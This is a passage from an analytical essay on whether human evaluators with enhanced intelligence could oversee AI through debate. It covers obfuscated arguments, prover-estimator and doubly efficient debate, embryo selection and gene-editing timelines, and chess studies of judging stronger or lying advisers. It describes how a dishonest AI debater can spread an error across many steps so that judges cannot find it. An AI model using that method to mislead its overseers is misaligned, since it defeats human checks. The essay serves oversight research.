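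Barnes and Christiano think that experts often know things they cannot prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. One reason is that experts have concepts that make their arguments much more compact. If a judge could learn those concepts, the honest debater could give the compact argument. This seems to me the most promising way for a judge's intelligence to help, because smarter people tend to learn difficult material faster.

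The benefit depends on how much the new concepts shorten the argument. If they let the judge treat every ten steps as one, the million-step argument becomes 100,000 steps long, and a block of 1,000 still covers only 1% of it. If they shorten it a thousandfold, the judge can read all of it. Good concepts in mathematics often save that much work or more, but someone has to discover them first, and a short proof may not exist.

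Experts may also trust a concept because it has worked many times, rather than because they can derive it from simpler principles. An AI system may have learned from millions of examples that a certain kind of training tends to go wrong. Even a very intelligent judge who has not seen the examples has little reason to believe this. Barnes and Christiano accept that debate is poorly suited to checking such knowledge.

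### Recognising a suspect argument

A judge might also learn to recognise obfuscated arguments by their general form. This could help much more than reading a larger block, because the judge would assess the whole argument at once. Suppose a judge rejects 80% of obfuscated arguments and 20% of sound ones on sight. If the two kinds are equally common, 80% of the arguments the judge accepts will be sound, compared with 50.025% for the judge who inspects 1,000 steps.

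The RSA-2048 argument is fairly easy to recognise as obfuscated. A judge can see that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. Failing to find an error is therefore a good sign that the proof is correct, but failing to find a factor is very little evidence that none exists. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular example to fool anyone.

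They could not find any such giveaway in the physics debates. The obfuscated arguments were long, and one mistake could ruin them, but the same was true of many honest arguments. The obfuscated arguments also did not reflect how the debater had reached the conclusion, but honest debaters too had to spell out things they had originally seen by intuition. The recipe for obfuscated arguments even includes choosing claims that sound like those an honest debater would make.

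One reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments. Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically and that he or she would welcome such experiments. The reader also suggested letting the honest debater argue that the opponent's whole approach was suspicious. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel an approach will get messy without being able to say why. A judge with similar experience might share that feeling, so domain expertise could matter as much as intelligence.

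Barnes later suggested, more hopefully, that obfuscated arguments may often be difficult to construct in ways that people can recognise, because they have to spread the chance of error over many claims. Doing so is easy when the question is whether a number has factors, but may be harder elsewhere. If researchers could find a rule for when such arguments are possible, a judge could apply it without being unusually clever. Without such a rule, a system trained on the judge's verdicts might learn to avoid whatever made its arguments look suspicious, as Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to avoid obvious mistakes.

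### Demanding an argument that survives errors

A judge can also reject any argument that a single false step would ruin, much as Christiano would reject a program that might never stop. The judge can then ask for an argument with enough independent support to survive many mistakes. Its conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are false, so checking a small sample of them would probably find at least one error.

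The table shows how likely a judge is to find a false step in a million-step argument if the false steps are scattered at random.

| Number of false steps | Judge inspects 100 steps | Judge inspects 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |

If an argument can fail only when at least 1,000 of its steps are false, an enhanced judge who reads ten times as many steps as an ordinary judge raises the chance of finding a false one from 9.5% to 63%.

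Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, prove a similar result for a judge who questions a single AI system. They object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, which developers may not be able to arrange. Their method works when a conclusion would still hold despite wrong answers at some fraction of its steps. The number of human judgements it needs is roughly proportional to one divided by that fraction. If the conclusion can tolerate errors in 1% of its steps, the method needs on the order of 100 judgements, however long the argument is. If it can tolerate errors in only 0.1%, the method needs about 1,000.

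They also cite a proof that no such method works for every calculation. When the result depends on every answer being right, the judge may have to check every answer. Greater intelligence doesn't change this if each answer has to be checked separately.

Many sound arguments are fragile in this way. A mathematical proof usually fails if one step is false, though a proof checker such as Lean can verify each step. The 60-page argument is harder to fix. Researchers could add more experiments, but they might have only one theory of why the results should hold for a larger model, and a second, independent theory may not exist.

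An argument can also look better supported than it is when its evidence shares an assumption, like the ten papers that all relied on one theory of why models behave as they do. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* (2026) calculates that if the errors in different pieces of evidence have a correlation of even 0.01, no number of pieces is worth more than 100 independent ones. The judge cannot detect this by checking the pieces one at a time. A smarter judge may be better at noticing the shared assumption, which seems more valuable than reading faster.

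### Writing out every step

Other researchers have tried to prevent obfuscated arguments by changing the rules of debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) look for rules under which an honest debater can win without much more computing power than it takes to solve the task being debated. They call the method doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge.

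The main example is a long legal contract written by an AI system. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but paying an expert to read the whole contract in every round of training would be far too expensive. In the simplest version of the method, Alice writes out all the reasoning behind an answer in steps that a person could judge. Bob checks it and points to a step that is wrong. The judge assesses only that step, so the number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is.

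Obfuscation no longer works because Alice cannot leave a difficult claim unexplained. She could not use "This number has no factors below X" as a step without writing out the reasoning behind it. In the million-step example, Bob could check every step, find the false one and show it to the judge. The judge who can take in only 100 steps would then do as well as the judge who can take in 1,000.

The difficulty is that all the reasoning has to exist in a form that people could check if they had enough time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives software as an example. An AI that writes a program would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. That takes a lot of work, and it may be impossible if the AI relies on patterns it cannot put into words.

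A more intelligent judge could accept larger steps, so Alice could write fewer of them. This would save computing power and might make it possible to write out some arguments that would otherwise be too long. But the judge would still have to be right about the disputed step. If the 60-page argument came down to whether a small model's behaviour is a good guide to a larger model's, narrowing the dispute to that question would not settle it.

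People would judge debates only during training. After that, the method accepts Alice's answer unless Bob finds a flaw, so a judge's mistakes in training could affect many later answers that no person reviews.

### Asking the challenger for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate tries to avoid writing everything out. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false step, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice, the prover, tries to show that Bob's estimates are wrong. The debate works as follows:

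1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is right.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the smaller claims. Alice gains if they imply that the earlier estimate was wrong in the direction Alice named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
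4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge.
5. The person judges that claim, and Alice gains or loses depending on how far Bob's last estimate was from the verdict, and in which direction.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, then splits the chosen one into ten again, and so on for six rounds. This gives a million possible final steps, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. Bob correctly says that the main claim is false and gives each of the first ten claims a 10% chance of being the false one. That chance falls to 1% in the second round and one in a million in the last. The judge checks the final step and almost certainly finds that it is true, but Bob's estimate was off by only a millionth. Alice therefore gains almost nothing, and Bob defeats the argument without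 finding the error.

The trouble is that Bob could use the same estimates against a sound argument. If every one of the million steps were true, Bob could still claim that one was false and be wrong by only a millionth at the end. An honest Alice would lose too. The method therefore guarantees a reward for honesty only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims cannot greatly change the probability of the main one. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being changed, then:

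probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A lower value of ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 400 of 600 did. To remove the majority, Bob would have to say that 100 of the 400 were wrong, which gives each an average 25% chance of being wrong. If the studies are sound, Alice can pick one and show that Bob's estimate is off by about 25 percentage points. Here ρ is 4, because changing each favourable study with a probability of 25% can be enough to change the conclusion for certain. If the conclusion instead needed all 600 claims to be true, ρ would be 600.

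Stability also determines how much training the method needs. In ordinary debate, with ten claims in each of six rounds, if Bob guessed at random, he would catch the one false step about once in a million debates. Under the new rules, the number of debates needed before training has a useful effect grows with ρ⁶, which would be about 4,000 if ρ were 4. A judge who read ten times as much would achieve a much smaller improvement.

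The guarantee requires a lot of computing power. The proved upper limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims per round. With ten claims, that factor alone is about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore intend the method for small values of q. Bob may also need less computing power in practice than the proof allows.

The theory was hard to check as well. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three other researchers found and fixed the mistake and are now co-authors. The July 2026 version uses the corrected definition.

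### Whether the repair solves the original problem

Barnes does not think prover-estimator debate should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Commenting on the Alignment Forum announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but said the original problem was to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same. A judge could always stay safe by rejecting both. The new method rejects false arguments but also sound ones that are unstable, which may include many of the arguments people need.

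I think this is right about the hardest cases, but the method is still useful because an honest system has a reason to look for a stable argument and needs to find only one. Barnes acknowledges that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. We don't know how often such evidence exists for questions about alignment.

The first attempt to train AI systems this way did not get far enough to answer that. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are very weak by 2026 standards, to debate the QuALITY stories, with stronger AI models in place of the human judge. The estimates did not reliably improve with training, and Alice's average reward stayed near or below zero. In one sample debate, Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and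 Bob's estimates were all close to 50%.

Guan and Hou argue that a system may not learn the intended behaviour even when the incentives are good in theory. They do not regard their results as refuting the method, and they did not test obfuscated arguments directly. Their debates were also short, while obfuscation is mainly a problem in long ones. Results from a model that cannot yet split a question sensibly are weak evidence of what a much stronger model would do.

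Other forms of debate have worked better in training. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment kept a weak judge reliable for longer, and *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) reports that extra rounds of debate can make weak judges harder to exploit. Both studies used problems whose answers researchers could check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The results are encouraging for debate in general, but an argument about a future model could be much harder to break into steps that either debater can assess.

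### What the judge still has to get right

All these methods reduce how much a person has to read, but none of them makes the person's judgement correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) lists a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input as separate requirements for a safety argument based on debate.

Prover-estimator debate tolerates occasional mistakes by the judge better than consistent ones. One commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a positive tone as more probable. Alice could then choose claims that exploit this bias, and Bob could not give estimates that were both consistent and in line with the judge's verdicts. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue, adding that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research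 and that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

People may also have to decide whether pieces of evidence are independent, since the simplest way to make an argument stable is to support it with several independent pieces. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if they are independent. A good way to compare judges of different ability would be to give them sets of studies, some of which share a hidden flawed assumption, and measure how often they notice. Barnes would like future debate experiments to use well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with the material, and to test whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline.

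A more intelligent judge would probably be better at spotting shared assumptions, but might be just as hopeful about a new safety scheme, because intelligence gives little protection against myside bias.

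## How much human intelligence could be raised, and when

No method now in use could raise an evaluator's IQ by 30 points (2 SD). Embryo selection, which some companies already sell, adds perhaps a quarter of that, and the child must grow up before working as an evaluator. The methods that might add 30 points or more all depend on steps nobody has carried out in people.

### What choosing among embryos can add

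Suppose a couple has ten embryos and implants the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. The expected gain, compared with implanting an embryo at random, is:

expected gain = expected maximum of n draws × SD among embryos × accuracy of the score

The first term depends only on the number of embryos. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 SD above the mean. The figure is 1.16 for five draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, so a thousand embryos would give only about twice the gain of ten.

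The second term is smaller than the population's 15-point SD because siblings resemble each other. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) assumes that siblings' genetic scores have half the variance of the population's, which gives 15/√2, or 10.6 points.

Accuracy is the correlation between the genetic score and IQ. In the general population, a score can predict IQ partly by picking up which families are well off, but that does not help parents choose between their own embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that companies therefore need to test their scores on siblings. One company reports a correlation of about 0.45 between its score and general intelligence among siblings. At that accuracy, the expected gain with ten embryos is 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.45, or 7.3 IQ points.

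### Why estimates of the gain differ

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected a gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing one embryo in ten, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that discusses their figures. Karavani and colleagues estimated the gain at about 3 points, or 2.5 with five embryos, the typical number from a cycle of in vitro fertilisation.

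The two teams' estimates differ mainly because they used different accuracies. Shulman and Bostrom were estimating what selection might achieve one day. They assumed that a score could capture all the genetic differences between embryos, which they took to have an SD of 7.5 points. In the formula above, this corresponds to an accuracy of 0.71, so the score would explain about half of the variation in IQ in the population (0.71² = 0.5). Karavani and colleagues estimated what selection could achieve at the time, using a score available in 2019 that explained 4.3% of the variation, an accuracy of 0.21.

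Newer estimates fall in between. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, gives an upper bound of about 6 points from ten embryos, which implies an accuracy of 0.37. The table shows the formula's results for all four accuracies.

| Source of the accuracy | Accuracy | Gain from 5 embryos | From 10 | From 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 0.21 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
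| Critic's upper bound | 0.37 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Company's figure | 0.45 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 0.71 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The company and its critics may disagree less than they seem to. Its researchers checked the score mainly against a 13-question test that takes a few minutes, then corrected for the test's unreliability. Without the correction, the accuracy is about 0.36, almost the same as the critic's upper bound. The correction is reasonable because parents and laboratories care about intelligence, not performance on one short test. But the company keeps its scoring method secret, so outsiders cannot check the accuracy figure.

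Advertisements can make the gain from embryo selection look twice as large as it is. The start-up Nucleus Genomics projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the difference between the highest and lowest embryos, the best one is only about 7 points above the average of the ten. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that professional organisations have called such companies' promises premature and reckless.

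Better data could somewhat raise the gain from embryo selection. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Branwen (2016) calculates an upper bound of 9 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, if a genetic score captured everything that common variants contribute. Rare variants might add more.

The gain is also an average, and any one child may differ a lot from it. In an example from Karavani and colleagues, two average parents choose among ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. They should expect a child with an IQ of about 106, but the 95% range is 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of scoring below 100. A laboratory therefore could not count on embryo selection to produce a capable evaluator, and would have to test the selected children as adults, as it would anyone else.

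### Larger gains from editing and repeated selection

Embryo selection is limited to the combinations of variants that chance produces in a couple's embryos, whereas editing could add favourable variants one after another. *Embryo editing* notes that the strongest variant in a 2015 study was worth about half an IQ point, and that the gains from several edits can add up.

*How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 essay by the co-founder of a gene-editing company, estimates that 500 edits would raise a child's IQ by about 50 points, while choosing the best of 500 embryos would add only 12. After readers questioned the model, its makers corrected two mistakes and raised the estimate for editing to about 85 points. A change that large makes the forecast too unstable to plan around.

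A more basic reason for caution about editing is that a variant associated with high IQ may have no effect itself and merely sit near one that does, since people usually inherit neighbouring variants together. This hardly affects embryo selection, because the chosen embryo gets both variants, but editing the wrong one achieves nothing. Statistical methods can help identify the right variant, though nobody has tested their results by editing people and measuring their intelligence.

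The estimates also extend far beyond the data. About 95% of people have IQs between 70 and 130. Adding 85 points to an average child's IQ would give 185, which only about 60 people alive would reach if IQ followed a perfect bell curve. One reader of *How to Make Superbabies* asked whether variants that are helpful one at a time might be harmful together. Height gives some reassurance, since Karavani and colleagues mention an extraordinarily tall basketball player whose genetic score for height was more than 4 SD above average. *How to Make Superbabies* cites the broiler chicken, which breeders have made about 40 SD heavier than its wild ancestor, mostly by combining existing variants. Broilers also have serious health problems, although their breeders did not try very hard to avoid them.

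Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar figure by a different route in his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He starts from a genetic score that explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ, a correlation of at least a third. A method that raised the score by 10 SD would therefore raise IQ by more than 3.3 SD, or 50 points. Choosing one embryo in ten raises the score by only about 1.1 SD, so he needs a method roughly nine times as powerful. Even this would take a child of average parents less than halfway to his goal of 7 SD. Reaching that goal would also require exceptional parents or a much more accurate score.

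One candidate is iterated embryo selection, which would repeat the selection several times before any child is born. Shulman and Bostrom describe the steps:

1. Choose the embryos with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn those cells into sperm and eggs, in six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large enough.

If each round added 7 points, seven rounds would add about 50 points in three and a half years. Later rounds would probably add less, because the embryos become more alike and the score was developed on people with more ordinary combinations of variants. The procedure would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the child would be less closely related to any one couple. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is the second step, making sperm and eggs from stem cells.

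### What nobody has done in people

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births of gene-edited children in 2018, and *How to Make Superbabies* reports that all three children from his experiments were healthy six years later. But he injected the editing tools directly into embryos, which leaves time for perhaps five edits before the cells have divided too many times.

To make hundreds of edits, researchers would have to work on stem cells, where they can check each change and discard damaged cells. The state of the art in early 2025 was about ten edits, according to the essay. They would then have to turn the edited cells into a healthy baby. A technique called super-SOX has greatly improved the survival of mice grown from stem cells, but its inventor was still looking for $4 million to test it in monkeys when the essay appeared.

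Benson-Tilsen considers this last step the main bottleneck. Besides the right DNA, a cell needs the right epigenetic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Sperm and eggs acquire these marks as they mature in the body, and researchers do not fully understand how to reproduce them in a laboratory. The law is another obstacle. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for heritable gene editing.

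Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up and let a laboratory start with people who already know machine learning. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* proposes editing the brain cells of living people. This would take hundreds of edits, and the editing tools would have to reach a large share of the brain's roughly 200 billion cells. Researchers have made a single targeted edit in about 60% of the neurons in a mouse's brain, which is still far from making hundreds of edits in a human brain.

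Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate is that editing adults' genes could raise intelligence by at most 2 or 3 standard deviations. Many genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is developing, so editing them in a 35-year-old might do nothing. The editing tools can also damage DNA. He is no more hopeful about electronic implants in the near term, because they provide fewer than 10,000 connections and he thinks a major effect would probably require more than a million.

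### Whether enhanced evaluators would arrive in time

An embryo that a couple selects today would be born in 2027. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) allows 20 to 25 years for an enhanced child to become an active researcher, which would be between 2047 and 2052.

| Method | Projected gain | Step not yet done in people | When an evaluator could start |
|---|---|---|---|
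| Embryo selection | About 7 points from ten embryos | None | 2047 to 2052 |
| Iterated selection | Several SD in theory | Making sperm and eggs from stem cells | 20 to 25 years after the first births |
| Embryo editing | 50 points or more | Making hundreds of edits and growing a baby from the edited cells | 20 to 25 years after the first births |
| Adult brain editing | 30 to 45 points at most | Delivering hundreds of edits to brain cells | Soon after the treatment works |

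If researchers made large-scale embryo editing safe within ten years, which would be fast, the first evaluators born from edited embryos would start work in about 2057 to 2062. Edited monkeys would probably have to grow up healthy before anyone tried editing human embryos this way.

AI systems already do some of the work these people would check, and the four years OpenAI allowed for its 2023 plan end in 2027. The commenter worried that AI as capable as people might arrive within 15 years, which would be too soon even for anyone born now. Even *How to Make Superbabies* gives a better than 50% chance that AI will have taken over the world before the first edited children grow up. It presents these children as a backup plan in case alignment proves too hard or something else delays AI.

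If AI development continues at its present pace, methods that start with an embryo cannot supply evaluators in time for the systems that laboratories are about to build. The fourth assumption therefore fails for these methods, however much they raise intelligence. Adult enhancement could still arrive in time, but only if several open problems were solved quickly.

AI might help solve the technical problems of gene editing. A laboratory can sequence a cell to see whether it has the right edits, so this research would be easier to check than a 60-page argument about a future model. But faster research would not make edited children grow up sooner, and nobody could measure their adult intelligence until they had.

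The assumption is much more plausible if governments or laboratories slow AI development for decades, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. A delay of a year or two would make almost no difference. After 25 years, even ordinary embryo selection could help if enough people used it, because a small rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of people with very high IQs. Among 100,000 children of average parents, about 135 would normally have an IQ above 145. With a 7-point gain and the same spread, about 565 would. Shulman and Bostrom likewise expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. A delay of 35 years or more might also leave time for gene editing.

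The post the commenter was answering argues that speeding up enhancement by ten years would be worthwhile even if it takes 40 or 50 years in all. The benefit depends on the risk in the meantime. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that someone builds an AI nobody can control, and that enhanced people could end this danger once they arrived. Bringing their arrival forward from 50 years to 40 would raise the chance that they arrive in time from 36% to 45%. If the yearly risk were 20%, their chance of arriving in time would be about 1 in 7,500, even with the speed-up.

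## Whether a few standard deviations matter against superhuman systems

Even if a long pause in AI development gave enhanced evaluators time to grow up and learn the field, they might still have to judge work by systems far more capable than they are. The fifth assumption is that their extra intelligence would widen the range of AI work people can trust. That depends on how large a gain of 30 IQ points is compared with the remaining gap between them and the AI systems.

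### Yudkowsky's scale of minds

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a long line. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all sit near the left end, and most of the line lies to the right of Einstein. His main reason is that Einstein's brain had the same parts as the village idiot's, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, while the chimpanzee's brain differs much more in design.

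He also thinks evolution left a lot of room for improvement. Human brains evolved for hunting and arguing over who gets the meat, and people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. If an important insight takes five minutes, a mind that wasted no time could have 5,760 of them in a month of 16-hour days.

On this view, raising an evaluator's IQ from 145 to 175 moves them a tiny distance along the line, which is negligible against a system far to the right. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) restates the argument and lists four ways to measure the distance: evolutionary work, number of neurons, brain structure and performance on tasks. The first three describe how a brain is made, but an evaluator's usefulness depends on performance, and a small difference in how two brains are made could produce a large difference in what they can do.

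Yudkowsky's later support for enhancement is consistent with the essay if the problem he wants enhanced people to solve lies just beyond the human range. People one or two steps beyond Einstein could then solve it, even though they would be barely smarter than he was on the essay's scale. Einstein discovered general relativity and the village idiot never would have, however similar their brains. Yudkowsky also wants AI development to stop first, so the problem would not get harder while the enhanced researchers work on it, whereas checking the output of AI systems gets harder as the systems get stronger.

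### How long computers took to cross the human range

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at Yudkowsky's drawing in 2006 and said that Einstein should be far off to the right. In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, later collected evidence that favours Hofstadter. The group compares people by their performance on tasks and concludes that the human range seems large relative to the space below it.

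Part of the evidence is how long computers took to go from human beginner level to the level of the best humans. The table combines AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) with its companion pages on English draughts, Go, StarCraft and image classification.

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any person | About 49 years |
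| English draughts | Beginner to better than any person | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any person | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Image classification | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

Computers took decades to progress from weak human play to the best human play in games, which suggests that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is not tiny. Differences in scientific achievement within the top 1% of ability also suggest that differences in human ability have large effects.

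But these times depend on how much effort and computing power people put into each task. AI Impacts also collected them in 2020, and language models have since gone from making mistakes in school arithmetic to solving open problems in mathematics, so an updated list would probably include some much faster crossings.

The comparison is also with the space below the human range, while an evaluator's difficulty comes from the space above it. Chess gives some idea of both. According to AI Impacts, a beginner has an Elo rating of about 800, an average player about 1500, and the best human on record 2882. The best program in July 2020 had a rating of 3558. The human range therefore covers about 2,080 points, three times the distance from the best human to that program. (The programs' ratings come from a separate list, so the comparison is rough.)

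By the Elo formula, an average player would score about one point in 140,000 games against the program, and the best human about one point in 50. The best human would score nearly 3,000 times as many points but still lose almost every game. These numbers could support both Hofstadter's view and Yudkowsky's.

Programs also kept improving after they passed the best human. They gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. At the later rate, a human player who gained 200 points would be as far behind the programs as before in a little over four years.

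One contributor to the LessWrong thread *discussion how broad is the human cognitive spectrum* thinks most human variation comes from harmful mutations that pull people below a peak, and that damaging a brain's performance is much easier than improving it. If so, the large difference between average and brilliant people is weak evidence of how much better someone beyond the peak would be.

### A worked example

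Whether 2 SD matter depends on how hard the problem is, which a formula from the theory of mental tests can illustrate:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−1.5(ability − difficulty)))

Here p is the chance that an evaluator finds the flaw in an argument. Ability and difficulty are both measured in SD above the human average, and an evaluator whose ability equals the difficulty finds the flaw half the time. The table compares an evaluator at 3 SD (IQ 145) with an enhanced evaluator at 5 SD (IQ 175).

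| Difficulty | Ability 3 | Ability 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 18% | 82% |
| 7 | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 0.06% |

The extra 2 SD multiply the odds of success by 20 in every row. At a difficulty of 4, this turns an evaluator who usually fails into one who usually succeeds. At 10 it makes no practical difference, because the evaluator still almost always fails. At 1 the success rate rises only slightly, but the evaluator misses one flaw in 400 instead of one in 21. A laboratory would value that highly if a single false acceptance could be disastrous.

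If a laboratory had equal numbers of arguments at each of the four difficulties, enhancement would raise the share of flaws found from 28% to 47%. Nearly all the improvement would come from arguments at difficulty 4.

The example is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the 1.5, which sets how quickly success falls as problems get harder. If it were 0.5, the same gain in ability would raise success at a difficulty of 10 from 3% to 8%, which might be worth having. Real research also needs several abilities and a lot of knowledge, but the formula represents them all with a single number.

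The units are also a problem, because IQ scores lose their meaning where there are too few people to rank. On a perfect bell curve, about one person in 3.5 million is at least 5 SD above average, so a test company would struggle to find enough of them to check its scale. About one in 10²³ would be at least 10 SD above average, and no such person has ever lived. Nobody could therefore measure a "difficulty of 10" by testing people.

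Giving the AI system an IQ test would not help. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that an AI system's excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assumptions about its abilities on others. A system might write arguments of difficulty 10 about mathematics and of difficulty 2 about its own motives, so the laboratory would have to determine the difficulty separately for each kind of work.

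### What chess players can do with better advice

Chess players have had superhuman advisers for twenty years, and people can use a program to check afterwards whether the advice was good. This makes chess a hard but convenient test of whether stronger players are better at judging advice from an even stronger adviser.

*Deception Chess*, an informal experiment on LessWrong, gave a weak player advisers who might be lying. Alex, rated perhaps 850, played against a computer that would normally have won. Three people rated around 1550 suggested moves, and two of them were secretly trying to make Alex lose. Alex judged each move on its merits, without trying to work out whom to trust, and won. Alex found recognising a good move much easier than thinking of one, as Leike would expect.

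But luck helped a lot. One liar planned to win Alex's trust and betray it later, but the computer played so badly that the game was decided before the liar had the chance. Earlier, the same liar had invented a danger to Alex's queen to talk Alex out of a promising move. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie saved the game. At the end, Alex thought there was a 70% chance that this liar was the honest adviser.

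The gap was wider in a second game, where Max was new to chess and the advisers were rated about 1900. By the end Max was sure that one adviser was lying, but had already made a losing capture on that adviser's recommendation, partly because time was short. Max could follow explanations only a move or two deep, so the honest adviser had to appeal to general principles, which the liars could do just as well. The organiser ran only these two games, and confusion about the notation spoiled part of the second.

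Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) ran a controlled study with 102 chess players at tournaments in Lebanon, reported in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*. For each of 20 positions, the players chose one of four answers about which side was better and by how much. They then saw another person's answers and could change their own. The two advisers were an International Master, who was right 75% of the time, and a casual player, who was right 15% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

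| Players | Correct alone | After good advice | After bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half | 41.8% | 50.8% | 38.4% |
| Weaker half | 31.2% | 42.5% | 26.1% |

Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players could tell good advice from bad when they did not know which adviser they had. The stronger half of players lost less from bad advice but also gained less from good advice, apparently because they trusted their own answers more. When they did not know which adviser they had, they kept 80% of the answers the adviser disagreed with, while the weaker half kept 64%. More able evaluators might likewise reject more of an AI system's work, whether good or bad.

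The study was a demanding test because the advice was an answer without reasons, and players had four minutes to reconsider ten positions. The advisers were also human. An evaluator with a 60-page argument would have far more information, though some of it might be misleading.

A study of grandmasters is more encouraging. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for ideas absent from human games. They asked four grandmasters for the best move in positions that illustrated each idea. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those positions and tried new positions based on the same ideas.

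Between the first positions and the new ones, the four grandmasters' agreement with AlphaZero rose from 0% to 42%, 25% to 42%, 33% to 58% and 38% to 44%. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that would weaken the opponent's king many moves later. The grandmaster had missed this, but could explain why it was strong after seeing the calculations. People near the top of the human range can sometimes understand ideas that they did not find themselves.

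Each grandmaster saw only 12 to 16 positions at each stage, and the later positions may have been easier. The grandmasters also knew that the advice came from a much stronger player that was not trying to deceive them. The study does not show that they would have rejected a bad move backed by equally impressive calculations. The higher-rated of the four grandmasters did not improve more, but a sample of four people with similar ratings was unlikely to reveal such a pattern.

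*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the sequences of moves chess programs recommend are often too hard for most players to follow, particularly non-experts. This is some reason to think that ability helps people use superhuman advice.

In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, human ability used to make a visible difference. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning a game with a rook move whose strength the programs of the time could not detect. By the time he won the 32nd world championship, such wins had become very rare. In the next final, which ended in August 2025, players drew 126 games. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) attributes the only ten wins to the death of one player.

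Correspondence chess does not show that human judgement has become worthless, because chess is probably a draw when both sides play well, so even a player with excellent judgement could not win. Correspondence chess has also reached a plateau, which alignment research presumably has not.

None of these studies answers the question directly. Researchers could show chess players rated from 1500 to 2800 two moves in the same position, one of them a serious mistake, along with a program's best argument for each. They would need positions where the better move depends on long-term plans, because, as *Suggestions for chess puzzles* points out, players can often verify a tactical solution themselves. Varying the program's strength would show whether 2800-rated players keep their advantage over weaker players as the program improves, or whether everyone ends up guessing.

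### Whether evaluators need only certify the first systems

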